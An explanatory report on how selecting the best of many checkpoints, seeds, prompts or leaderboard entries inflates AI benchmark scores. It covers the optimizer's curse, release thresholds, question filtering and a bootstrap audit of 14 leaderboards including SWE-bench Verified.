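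Benchmarks that were noisy in one of these ways were usually noisy in the others. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82 percent of the variation in starting-weight noise and 86 percent of the variation in data-order noise. Checkpoint noise is a practical substitute for the other two because it can be measured from a single training run. Madaan and colleagues (2024) had measured noise by training ten models with different seeds, which takes far too much compute for large models. The correlation helps identify noisy benchmarks, but the three kinds of noise may still differ in size.

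In one of the one-billion-parameter runs, scores on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. Noise on some tests was much lower for larger models. On HumanEval, noise was 12 percent of the average score for Ai2's smallest OLMo 2 model and 4 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, partly because the larger model's average was higher. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, noise was only 0.5 percent for the smallest model and 0.3 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model.

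Heineman and colleagues also found that a benchmark with more questions is not always less noisy. Their benchmark of more than 30,000 questions generated by a language model had more checkpoint noise than a sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy, an older set of science questions written for people.

Measuring a gain only at the last checkpoint can even give it the wrong sign. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a short warm-up on artificial symbol sequences improves later pretraining. They made 12 comparisons across model sizes and data mixtures, and calculated each gain both from the last checkpoint and as an average over six checkpoints. On the grammar test, the two estimates had opposite signs in half of the comparisons. In one, a gain of 2.9 points at the last checkpoint became a loss of 0.3 points on average. For the average score across ten tasks, the two estimates always had the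 same sign but still differed by about half a point.

When developers choose the best version of a large pretrained model, checkpoints matter more than seeds. Heineman and colleagues used about 23,000 processor-hours to train just 20 small models. Few developers could afford to repeat the pretraining of a leading model to pick the best result, but saved checkpoints only need to be tested. Developers can also afford to repeat fine-tuning.

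### A better model or a better recipe

Suppose an old version's true performance is 70 percent, and a new recipe produces models that also average 70 percent. The developer trains several with different seeds and releases the one that scores 73 percent on the selection set. On fresh questions, it scores 71.5 percent. The developer announces a three-point gain, but the released model's real gain is 1.5 points. The recipe's gain is zero, because models trained with it still average 70 percent.

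The released model's score has several parts:

score on the selection set = recipe's average + this model's real advantage + its luck on these questions + answer noise

Picking the highest score favors models with a real advantage as well as models that were lucky on the test. Customers keep the real advantage because they use the released model, not another model trained with the same recipe, so the score overstates their gain by 1.5 points. A researcher who concludes that the new recipe is three points better is off by all three points.

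The real part of a lucky seed's advantage depends on the kind of training, as Jordan showed by training 60,000 image classifiers for each of several training lengths. He split a 10,000-image test in half, because if lucky seeds produce better models, the networks that do well on one half should also do well on the other. After 64 passes through the data, the best quarter of networks on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second. Jordan estimated that the variance in true performance was about a twentieth of the variance in test scores, so a standard deviation of 0.15 points in test scores corresponds to only about 0.03 points in true performance.

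This was because the networks' errors were nearly independent. Some images were misclassified more often than others, but a network that misclassified one image was no more likely than usual to misclassify another. Treating the errors as independent predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. After only four passes, the same calculation predicts 0.22 points, but the observed figure was 0.56, so some of those networks really were better than others.

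Jordan found real differences between runs in other settings too. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT-large many times and kept the best result, which substantially improved their validation scores. Jordan's analysis supports this strategy for BERT-large, whose runs differ in true performance, but for the smaller BERT-base the strategy would mostly select models that suit the validation questions. He also found real differences when the test data was of a different kind from the training data. Language model benchmarks often differ from the training data in this way, so his near-zero result for image classifiers probably does not apply to language models.

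*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) describes a similar test of certified local robustness, the guarantee that small changes to an image will not alter a classifier's answer. The correlation between seeds' results on two test sets was at least 0.966 for handwritten digits, but fell as low as 0.311 for images of frost on Mars. The high scores of lucky seeds on digits almost entirely reflected better models, while much of the lucky seeds' advantage on frost disappeared on new images.

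Few direct tests of this kind exist for current language models, but *SD-Search* provides limited evidence. If seeds changed only which questions a model happened to get right, a standard deviation of 2.2 to 2.8 points on 125 questions should fall below 0.6 on more than 3,000. It was 0.6 to 1.0, so some of the variation probably reflects real differences between the models, although the tests also differ in content.

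The Greek experiment is a clearer case of training luck making a real difference between models. A model that omits its answer line on 41 percent of questions would probably do so on new questions too, so a developer is right to discard it. The best of the three models scored 2.6 points above their average but only 0.2 above the runner-up, so choosing it mostly avoids a bad run. Its score is a poor estimate of what the same training recipe would produce next time.

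In other cases, little of the apparent gain remains on new questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several published methods for improving a small DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the gains were within the range that the original model's score varied by chance. Models trained with reinforcement learning also did significantly worse on the newer AIME 2025. A harder exam could explain part of that drop, but models trained by supervised fine-tuning dropped less.

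The distinction also affects the version after the released one. If the developer continues training the lucky model, the next version may keep its real advantage. But if the developer applies the same recipe to a new base model with a new seed, it should expect only the recipe's average result. The next version's gain can then be disappointing even if the recipe is no worse.

Researchers can separate the two claims by choosing which run to report. *LODESTAR* uses the median-scoring run of three for its detailed comparisons, which is a reasonable guide to what the recipe normally achieves. Ai2's published Tülu 3 scores come from the best runs, so they are relevant to users of those models but too high as estimates of the recipe.

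## How choosing the best score inflates the gain

A company that estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated. The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and calculated its size. Their results also apply to model versions, with candidates in place of projects and benchmark scores in place of estimates.

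Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the bias is never negative on average. The best candidate is the one with the highest true performance, whether or not it wins. The winner's true performance is no higher than the best candidate's, and its score is at least as high. So the winner's score exceeds the winner's true performance by at least as much as the best candidate's score exceeds the best candidate's true performance. The gap for the best candidate averages zero because that candidate wasn't picked for its score. The proof works for any number of candidates and any pattern of noise, but it doesn't give the size of the bias.

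### The formula

The size of the inflation depends partly on how far the highest of several random draws tends to lie above the average. A single draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, has an 84 percent chance of being below 1. The chance that eight independent draws are all below 1 is 0.84 to the eighth power, or about 25 percent, so the highest of the eight usually exceeds 1, and its average is 1.42.

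| Number of draws (K) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the highest | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

If all the candidates are equally good and their noise is independent, the bias is this number times the standard error. For ten equal models with a standard error of 2 points, the bias is 1.54 × 2, or about 3 points, which is the false gain in the opening example.

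Real candidates differ in quality, and some of their noise is shared. Hu and Tang handle both with a simple model of each candidate's score:

measured score = group average + real difference + shared noise + own noise

Noise shared by all candidates, mostly from an unusually easy or hard selection set, does not affect which one wins, and it averages zero on a fresh selection set. The remaining variation comes from real differences between candidates, with a standard deviation of s (the real spread), and from each candidate's own noise, with a standard deviation of e. If the two are independent, their variances add, and the spread of the measured scores is √(s² + e²).

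The winner's measured lead over the group average is therefore √(s² + e²) times the number in the table. Part of that lead is real and part is luck. When both are normally distributed, they contribute on average in proportion to their variances, so the real part is s²/(s² + e²) of the total. This fraction is the *reliability* of the scores, the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. The rest of the lead is the overstatement:

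overstatement = (1 − reliability) × spread of measured scores × expected maximum

Suppose a developer has eight candidates with a real spread of 1 point, and each score has its own noise of 1.5 points. The spread of the measured scores is √(1 + 2.25), or 1.8 points. On average, the winner looks 1.42 × 1.8 = 2.6 points better than the group average. The reliability is 1/3.25, or 31 percent, so the winner is really 0.8 points better. Its score is therefore 1.8 points too high. If the old version's score isn't inflated, the announced gain is also 1.8 points too high.

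A noise level of 1.5 points is realistic for a 500-question benchmark. By Wang's rule, the difference between two models that score around 70 percent has a standard error of about 2 points. That difference includes the noise in both models' scores, so the noise in each score is 2/√2, or roughly 1.5 points.

### What makes the overstatement larger or smaller

The next table varies one quantity of this example at a time. Leads and spreads are in points, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

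| Candidates | Real spread | Own noise | Winner's measured lead | Winner's real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

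Adding candidates has a diminishing effect. Going from 8 to 16 adds 0.4 points to the overstatement, and going from 16 to 100 adds another 0.9. The real improvement grows too. At this level of reliability, there are about 2.25 points of overstatement for every point of real improvement, however many candidates the developer tries.

Noise matters more. If a developer uses four times as many questions, the noise halves and the overstatement falls from 1.8 to 0.6 points. The winner's real lead also rises, because the developer is more likely to pick a good candidate with a more precise test. With twice the original noise, the winner looks 4.5 points better than average but is really only about half a point better.

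The bias is largest when the candidates are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, differences in true performance can only reduce the amount by which the winning score exceeds the best candidate's true performance. Such differences also can only reduce the amount by which the winning score exceeds the winner's own true performance, because the winner can't be luckier than the luckiest candidate, and the luckiest candidate is certain to win only when all the candidates are equally good. The paper also shows that with equally good candidates, the number of extra correct answers due to selection grows with the square root of the number of questions. The bias as a percentage of the test is therefore inversely proportional to that square root.

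Real differences have to be quite large before the bias becomes negligible. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three alternatives whose true values were evenly spaced. With gaps of one standard deviation of the noise, the decision maker picks the best alternative 73 percent of the time, yet the winner's estimate is 0.54 standard deviations too high. With gaps twice as wide, the best alternative wins 92 percent of the time and the bias is 0.21. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives these bias figures, after an error in the simulation had led Smith and Winkler to report 0.22 for the narrower gaps and a quarter of the corrected bias for the wider ones.

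The formula also assumes that real differences follow a bell curve. One very bad candidate can make the real spread look large, but that candidate had no chance of winning, and the differences among the leaders may still be small. Hu and Tang found that the formula overstates how reliable scores are when groups contain such outliers, so it can understate the bias.

### Releasing a candidate only if it beats the old version

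A developer with only one candidate can still inflate the measured gain by releasing the candidate only if it outscores the current version. Hu and Tang give the example of a candidate that is truly worse by one standard error of the measured gain. It outscores the current version only if random error raises its measured gain by more than one standard error, which happens 16 percent of the time. In those cases the measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, because that is the mean of a standard normal draw given that it exceeds 1.

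The same calculation for other candidates, with everything in standard errors, gives:

| True difference from the old version | Chance of release | Average measured gain if released | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 0.37 | 2.37 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| +1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| +2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.06 |

In the second row, with a standard error of 2 points, a developer would announce a gain of about 1 point for a model that is 2 points worse. The rule adds little to the measured gain of a clearly better candidate, since it would have passed anyway. The inflation is therefore likely to be largest late in a project, when most changes make no difference or make the model worse.

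Choosing the best of several candidates and then applying this rule combines the two effects. The formula in the previous section accounts only for choosing the best candidate. The rule adds little inflation when the best candidate nearly always beats the old version, and more when it often doesn't.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often the combined procedure accepts an update that doesn't improve the model. The models were ordinary classifiers for data in tables, mostly built from decision trees, and the updates were changes such as a different model type. For each task, Sunaryono held out some data, chose the best update using the rest, and accepted it if its validation score improved at all. Across five collections of tasks, between 12.5 and 25.6 percent of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on the held-out data. This was true of 38 to 64 percent of the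 updates with a validation gain of half a point or less, compared with 0 to 4 percent of those that gained more than 2 points.

Those thresholds would be too low for many language model benchmarks. Sunaryono's validation sets had up to 1,800 rows, and a 500-question benchmark is almost twice as noisy as the largest of them. But on any benchmark, a rule that accepts every positive gain should let through many tiny ones that are mostly noise.

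### When the inflation in two versions cancels

We have assumed so far that the old version's score is not inflated. If the old version was also the best of eight, with the same noise and real spread, its score is also 1.8 points too high, and the two errors cancel on average. The gain in any single announcement can still be too high or too low, because the two errors are rarely exactly equal.

The two versions' scores are no longer equally inflated if the developer tries more candidates than it did last time. If the old version was the best of 4 candidates, its score is inflated by 1.3 points on average. Choosing the new version from 16 raises that to 2.2 points, so the apparent gain is 0.9 points too high on average.

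A smaller test has a similar effect. Suppose the developer chose the old version by its score on 2,000 questions and, to save money, chooses the new one using a random 500 of them. The old version's score is 0.6 points too high and the new version's is 1.8 points too high, which exaggerates the gain by 1.1 points.

Retesting only the old version can also inflate the gain, though less obviously. A developer may have a good reason to do it, such as a change in the agent software or time limits since the old version came out. But the old version loses the benefit of its lucky answers, while the new version keeps the score from the run that got it selected. On MATH500, Wang found that answer noise usually accounted for at least four-fifths of the variance left after pairing. If four-fifths of the old version's 1.8 points of inflation came from answer noise, a retest on the same questions would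 remove about 1.4 points, and the gain would be too high by that amount. The other 0.4 points come from questions that happened to suit the old version, and would remain unless the questions changed. Retesting both versions would treat them equally.

The effect of the choice of baseline adds up over a series of releases. If every announcement uses the previous version's published score as its baseline, each version's inflation raises its own announced gain and lowers the next one by the same amount. The total gain announced over ten releases is then wrong only by the last version's inflation minus the first one's. If the developer instead retests the old version before each announcement, every release can add its own 1.4 points of inflation to the total.

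An inflated old score can also hide a real gain. The measured gain is the new score minus the old one, so good luck in the old score makes the gain look smaller. In Hu and Tang's prompt-rewriting experiments, when the current version had itself won an earlier selection, the next accepted gain was overstated only about half as much as the formula predicts for a fresh test.

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found a large apparent loss that came almost entirely from choosing baselines that were high partly by luck. They reanalyzed a benchmark that tests coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for particular kinds of work. Each agent had tried each task up to three times in each condition. They selected the combinations of agent and task in which the agent had passed at least 80 percent of its attempts without skills.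 Measured against those same attempts, adding skills appeared to lower the pass rate by 16.1 points. When they scored the same combinations on attempts not used to select them, the loss shrank to 0.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 3.1.

### Candidates that resemble one another

Trying a hundred nearly identical candidates gives a developer far fewer than a hundred chances at a lucky score. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good alternatives, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, so the higher one is usually an overestimate. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so choosing between them introduces no bias.

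The *effective number of candidates* expresses this resemblance as a count: it is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same selection effect. In the example of a 500-question benchmark, each score has a standard error of 2 points and half of its variance is shared. If the candidates are equally good, eight of them then produce the same bias as about four independent ones. With a hundred candidates, the effective number is about 16. (The formula with own noise of 1.5 points already leaves out the shared part, so a reader who uses it should keep the actual number of candidates and not make the adjustment twice.)

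Models can resemble one another even when different teams build them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with the 62 percent that independent errors would produce. They disagreed on 15 percent of images instead of the expected 38 percent, so roughly 60 percent of the noise in their scores was shared. The selection bias would therefore be a little over a third smaller than for independent models. The paper also found high similarity among models produced by automated searches over training settings, which is closer to how a single developer produces candidates. It gives similarity between models as one reason why researchers had used ImageNet for years with little sign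 of overfitting to its test images.

The most direct measurements for language models come from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), which studies the common practice of trying many prompts on a small set of questions and reporting the best score. It tested two small models on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and sorting news stories by topic. Records of which questions each prompt got right were then used to simulate the selection repeatedly, with up to 100 prompts and 20 to 200 questions. The bias, meaning the amount by which the best score overstated the prompt's true performance, grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of questions. On the subjectivity task, it was 8.8 percentage points for the best of 100 prompts on 100 questions.

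The preprint also estimates the effective number of prompts in two ways. One is based on the number of independent patterns in the table of right and wrong answers, and the other works backward from the size of the selection effect. By both methods, groups of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones.

The simple formula can't produce an 8.8-point bias from effective numbers this small. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of at most 5 points, so the best of 3.5 independent candidates would be less than 5 points too high. A bias of 8.8 points would take at least 16 independent candidates. The preprint's effective numbers are good evidence that the prompts were very similar, but multiplying them by a standard error doesn't reliably predict the bias. The actual number of prompts is a poor guide too, because correcting the winning score as if every prompt were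 independent overshot so far that it was worse than no correction.

The effective number of candidates also depends on how the developer produces them. It was only 2 to 4 percent of the actual number for prompts written by a language model, and 14 to 24 percent for prompts written by people or made by rewording existing ones. The preprint's hypothesis was the opposite. Group size could explain some of the difference, since the percentage tends to fall as a group of similar candidates grows. Still, the result suggests that a developer who asks a model for a hundred variations may be getting the same few ideas repeatedly.

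Choosing among similar candidates also achieves little, because candidates that make the same mistakes are usually about equally good. This affects how a developer should divide a fixed testing budget between candidates and questions. With the real spread at 1 point and a budget of 4,000 answers, testing 8 candidates on 500 questions each yields a real lead of 0.8 points and an overstatement of 1.8. Testing 32 candidates on 125 questions each yields a slightly smaller real lead, under 0.7 points, and an overstatement of almost 6. The prompt-selection preprint likewise found that nearly the whole budget should go to more questions on tasks where scores were already near their ceiling, while trying more prompts was worthwhile where there was still room to improve.

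### Questions that older models failed

Selection can exaggerate a gain even if the new version was the only candidate, because benchmark makers often discard questions that existing models can answer, to keep the benchmark difficult. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Leading models had to try each question before it could be submitted, and questions they answered correctly were rejected. This filtering lowers the scores of the models used in it but does not lower newer models' scores in the same way, so the gap between them is partly a result of how the questions were chosen.

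Miller's example shows how large the effect can be. A model's success rates on a set of questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it averages 50 percent. If a developer tests the model once on every question and keeps only the ones it fails, its score on those is zero. Some of the failures were bad luck, however, and on a second try the model would get a third of them right. A new version with exactly the same abilities would also get a third right, and a developer who compared that score with the original zero would report a gain of 33 percentage points even though the new version is no better.

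Retesting the old version corrects that error but leaves another. The new version might also average 50 percent over all possible questions but have difficulty with different ones. The filter tended to remove questions that are easy for the old version, but those questions are no easier than average for the new one. The new version therefore scores 50 percent on the remaining questions, while the old version still gets only 33 percent on the retest. The false gain of 17 points remains because it comes from the choice of questions, not from luck in answering them.

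Phan and colleagues found that models did score above zero on the finished exam, which they attribute to this kind of inconsistency in the models' answers. They caution that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. In 823 of Zhang and Long's 1,421 combinations, the agent had failed every attempt without skills. Adding skills raised the score in 365 of these and lowered it in none, since a score of zero cannot fall. Many of those improvements were probably real, because skills helped considerably across the whole benchmark, but these combinations could not have shown any harm.

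Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested how well a filter built with one model works against others, using 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. To remove questions that a model could answer from the four options alone, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options without the question, eight times in shuffled order, and dropped every question it got right at least five times. Haiku's score from the options alone fell from 38.3 percent to 20.4 percent on the 8,128 questions that remained. That is below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the filter had kept many questions on which Haiku tends to pick a wrong option. GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, scored 51.5 percent on the remaining questions, also from the options alone.

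On the filtered set, GPT-5.6 leads Haiku by 31 points at this task. On the rejected questions, eleven of twelve other models scored between 52 and 79 percent. If GPT-5.6 did about as well there, its lead on the full examination would be 13 to 22 points, and the filter would have added 9 to 18. The rest looks like a real difference in ability. After Ovcharov corrected for models' tendency to favor certain answer positions, 14 of 18 models could get almost nothing from the options in the filtered set. The four that could included GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a filter built with a small model seems to work against models of similar strength but fail against much stronger ones.

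Researchers had noticed the problem with earlier models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that filtering generally lowers every model's score, but may exaggerate how hard the questions are for the model used to filter them. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that collecting examples that current models get wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark.

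The disadvantage can extend to models related to the one used for filtering. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its creators discarded questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and later wrote more questions without this filter. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that other models from the GPT-3 family did significantly better on the unfiltered questions, though those questions may also be easier for other reasons. A developer's successive versions are often related in the same way. If the old version shares the filtering model's weaknesses and the new version no longer has them, the benchmark will show a larger gain than unfiltered questions would, even though neither version was used for filtering.

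## How inflated the top scores on public leaderboards are

Calculating how inflated a winning score is requires knowing how noisy the candidates' scores are, how much of that noise they share, and how much the candidates really differ. Developers usually don't disclose all of this. Public leaderboards are easier to study because many of their operators publish which questions each entry got right. Xu and colleagues used such records to estimate the inflation of top scores on 14 benchmarks. An entry is usually a model, but on some benchmarks it is a model together with its agent software. The top score on a leaderboard is selected from everyone's published entries instead of from one developer's candidates.

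### Estimating inflation from one set of results

With the *bootstrap*, a standard statistical technique, researchers can estimate inflation without knowing any entry's true performance. They treat the existing test as if it were the unlimited supply of questions and draw new tests from it at random. An entry's score on the original test stands in for its true performance. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the version used by Xu and colleagues works like this:

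1. Draw 268 tasks at random, returning each one before drawing the next, so that some come up more than once. Keep every entry's result on each task.
2. Score all the entries on the drawn tasks and rank them.
3. Take the entry that came first in this resample, and subtract its original score from its score on the resample.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.

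The result estimates how far the first-place score tends to exceed the winner's true performance. The method keeps all entries' results on each task together, so it accounts for entries that fail on the same tasks and doesn't require guessing an effective number of candidates.

The same steps give an estimate for every other place in the ranking. Low scores tend to be too low for the same reason that top scores are too high. When Xu and colleagues ranked seven models on half of a customer-service benchmark, the model in fifth place scored about two points higher on the other half.

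An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks instead of 268, but it underestimates the inflation when entries are nearly tied. Suppose two entries both have a true performance of 75 percent and independent errors. The higher of their two scores will overstate that performance by 1.1 points on average. Now suppose one entry leads by two points on this test. An ordinary bootstrap treats that gap as real, so the leading entry scores higher in about three-quarters of the resamples, and the estimated inflation is only 0.84 points. With 268 tasks, scores vary more by chance, so the gap matters less, and the estimate after rescaling is 0.95 points. With 12 tasks, it is almost 1.1.

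But if the two-point gap is real, the true inflation is 0.84 and the smaller resamples overestimate it. The size of the resample is therefore a compromise. Xu and colleagues set it to the number of questions raised to the power of 0.9, which gives 268 for a test of 500. They fixed this rule before looking at the results.

### The audit of 14 benchmarks

Five of the benchmarks are versions of SWE-bench. The Bash-only version has the same 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified but runs every model with the same simple agent. Tau2-Bench simulates customer service in three industries. The LiveBench results cover three question types and a pooled score. An AI judge assesses models' replies in AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench.

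Xu and colleagues also recorded each entry's rank in every resample. An entry's *rank interval* covers the middle 80 percent of those ranks, and a group of entries forms a *tier* if all their intervals share at least one rank.

| Benchmark | Questions | Entries | Top score | Estimated inflation, in points | Entries in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.9 | 13 |
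| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 41 | 76.8 | 1.1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 36.5 | 0.6 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.5 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 0.5 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.1 | 2 |
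| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 0.1 | 1 |
| LiveBench Coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7 | 1.1 | 2 |
| LiveBench Language | 140 | 81 | 69.8 | 1.9 | 4 |
| LiveBench Instruction Following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.9 | 19 |

The estimated inflation ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeds one point on seven of the benchmarks. The two largest estimates come from the two tests with 50 questions. The number of entries matters much less, because weak entries have almost no chance of coming first however many there are. The top score is inflated by half a point on AlpacaEval 2, which has 208 entries, and by three points on Tau2 Airline, which has seven. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom have the same number of questions and entries, but the leader on Telecom is well ahead of the others and close to a perfect score, so luck had little to do with its win.

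Adding questions to a benchmark would reduce this inflation, but slowly. Using the SWE-bench Verified results, Xu and colleagues calculate that keeping the top score's inflation below one point would take about 630 tasks, below half a point about 2,500, and below a tenth of a point about 63,000. These figures assume that the same entries compete and that the leading ones are equally good.

### SWE-bench Verified and its records

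Two entries that used Claude Opus 4.5 with different agent software shared first place on SWE-bench Verified at 79.2 percent. The correction lowers both scores to 78.3 percent. An entry built on ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code came third with 78.8 percent, two tasks behind. The two leaders came first in 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the resamples, and the third entry came first in 26.4 percent.

Those percentages make the ranking look somewhat less stable than it is. Each resample has 268 tasks, so it is noisier than the real test and more likely to reverse a genuine gap between the entries.

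The size of the top tier also depends on the method. It has 13 entries with 80 percent intervals, but 24 with 95 percent intervals. The tasks come from only 12 software projects, and tasks from the same project may be hard for the same entries. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, notes that one project, Django, supplies 850 of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench, from which the Verified tasks were selected. When Xu and colleagues let the results for each project rise or fall together, the top tier shrank to four entries. That check also adds less noise than a 268-task resample, and the lower noise alone narrows the intervals. The estimated inflation barely changed, so it is more reliable than the size of the tier.

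Seven of the 13 rises in this leaderboard's top score in 2025 were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Those rises could still be real, because each earlier record was also the highest of many entries, so part of the inflation cancels when the two scores are compared. Similarly, first place leads fifth by 2.4 points before correction and 2.1 after it, because the fifth-place score is also inflated.

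Luck can easily set a record. Suppose the record holder's score is 0.9 points too high and a new entry is exactly as good. By Wang's rule, the new entry's noise is about 1.3 points, so it has roughly a one-in-four chance of beating the record. With three such entries, the chance that at least one beats the record is better than even. Nobody announces the attempts that fall short, so the series of records only goes up.

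Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim the top score only if their lead exceeds the estimated inflation. This threshold is a minimum, because a one-point lead would meet it but is only about half of the 1.8-point standard error for a paired difference at this level of performance.

Several small rises can still add up to clear progress. OpenAI reports that the best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9 percent in the summer of 2025 to 80.9 percent six months later. That six-point rise is more than three standard errors, though few of the individual rises were large enough to distinguish from luck.

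### How well the correction works

To test the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's questions into random halves 200 times. They ranked the entries on one half, corrected the scores, and compared them with the same entries' scores on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the first-place score across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73.

On some benchmarks, the correction was much further off than the average suggests. On LiveBench Instruction Following, which has 50 questions split into halves of 25, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high and the correction removed only 4.6. On Tau2 Airline, which also has 50 questions, the score was 4.4 points too high and the correction removed 5.9. Across all 14 benchmarks, the correction removed too much on five and too little on nine.

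They also ran a simulation in which the true performance was known. They fitted a statistical model to the SWE-bench Verified results, with an ability for each entry and a difficulty for each task, and generated 100 artificial leaderboards from it. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction reduced this error to 0.21 points, while an ordinary bootstrap reduced it to 0.46.

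Removing the average bias does not make an individual score precise. In the simulation, it reduced the root-mean-square error of the winning score only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction is the same whichever entry comes first, so it cannot distinguish a lucky winner from one whose score reflects its ability.

The correction is least suitable when one model is clearly better. In a small example with two models and 500 questions, Xu and colleagues gave one model a true lead of ten points. That model almost always wins, so the true inflation is less than a hundredth of a point, but the correction still subtracts 0.18 points.

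For SWE-bench Verified, the estimate of 0.9 points is probably too low. It averages the two places that the tied leaders occupy, and the figure for first place alone is 1.12. Of the six rules for resample size that Xu and colleagues tried on real leaderboards, the one used for this estimate also gave the smallest correction, and the others gave up to 1.91 points. The split test also suggests a higher figure. With half of the tasks, the winner's score was 1.96 points too high, and doubling the number of tasks should divide that by about √2, which gives 1.4, close to the inflation in the simulation.

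### Whether the winner is the best entry

An inflated top score is a separate problem from the wrong model winning. In another version of the two-model example, the true scores are 50.0 and 50.5 percent. The worse model wins 43 percent of the time, but a user who always picks the winner loses only about 0.2 points of true performance on average, while the winner's score is 1.2 points too high.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) tests how often the top-ranked model is really the best, using data modeled on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, where Hugging Face ranked models with downloadable weights. Over repeated draws of the test questions, the reported winner was truly the best model only 0 to 58 percent of the time. The paper also adapts an established method for listing every model that could plausibly be the best, so that the list includes the true best model at least 95 percent of the time.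 The lists for six tasks contained 8 to 35 models.

We should expect numbers this low when many models are almost equally good. If 20 models were practically tied, each would come first about one time in 20. The result is a good reason to distrust the claim that a particular model is number one, but it doesn't show that the models near the top are poor choices, and it doesn't measure how inflated their scores are.

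Even comparing two models chosen in advance often gives no clear answer. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) analyzes question-by-question results from 40 comparisons between small models on an earlier version of the same leaderboard. In seven of them, the models scored within two points of each other. Four statistical tests all showed that six of these differences could be due to chance, but gave conflicting results for the seventh.

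### What the estimates leave out

The audit covers only submitted entries, so it misses candidates that a developer tried and never published. For example, Singh and colleagues report that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. Developers choose among such candidates before they submit an entry, so the effect of that choice adds to the estimates in the table.

Submitting the best of five runs would also raise a team's expected score by about 0.8 to 2.1 points, given the variation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified. That could be more than the inflation the audit estimates for the whole leaderboard.

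Xu and colleagues treat each entry's recorded answers as fixed, and they caution that the audit does not measure how much scores would change if the models answered again or the judges graded again. Some of this variation still enters the estimates. If an agent passes one task and fails a similar one by chance, the resampling captures that scatter along with the differences between tasks. It cannot capture anything that shifts a whole run, such as a slow connection or a lenient judge, and it cannot show how much of the inflation would disappear in a rerun.

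The method also assumes that the questions are a fair sample of the work that matters. It does not correct for leakage or for teams that study the leaderboard and adjust their next entry to suit it.

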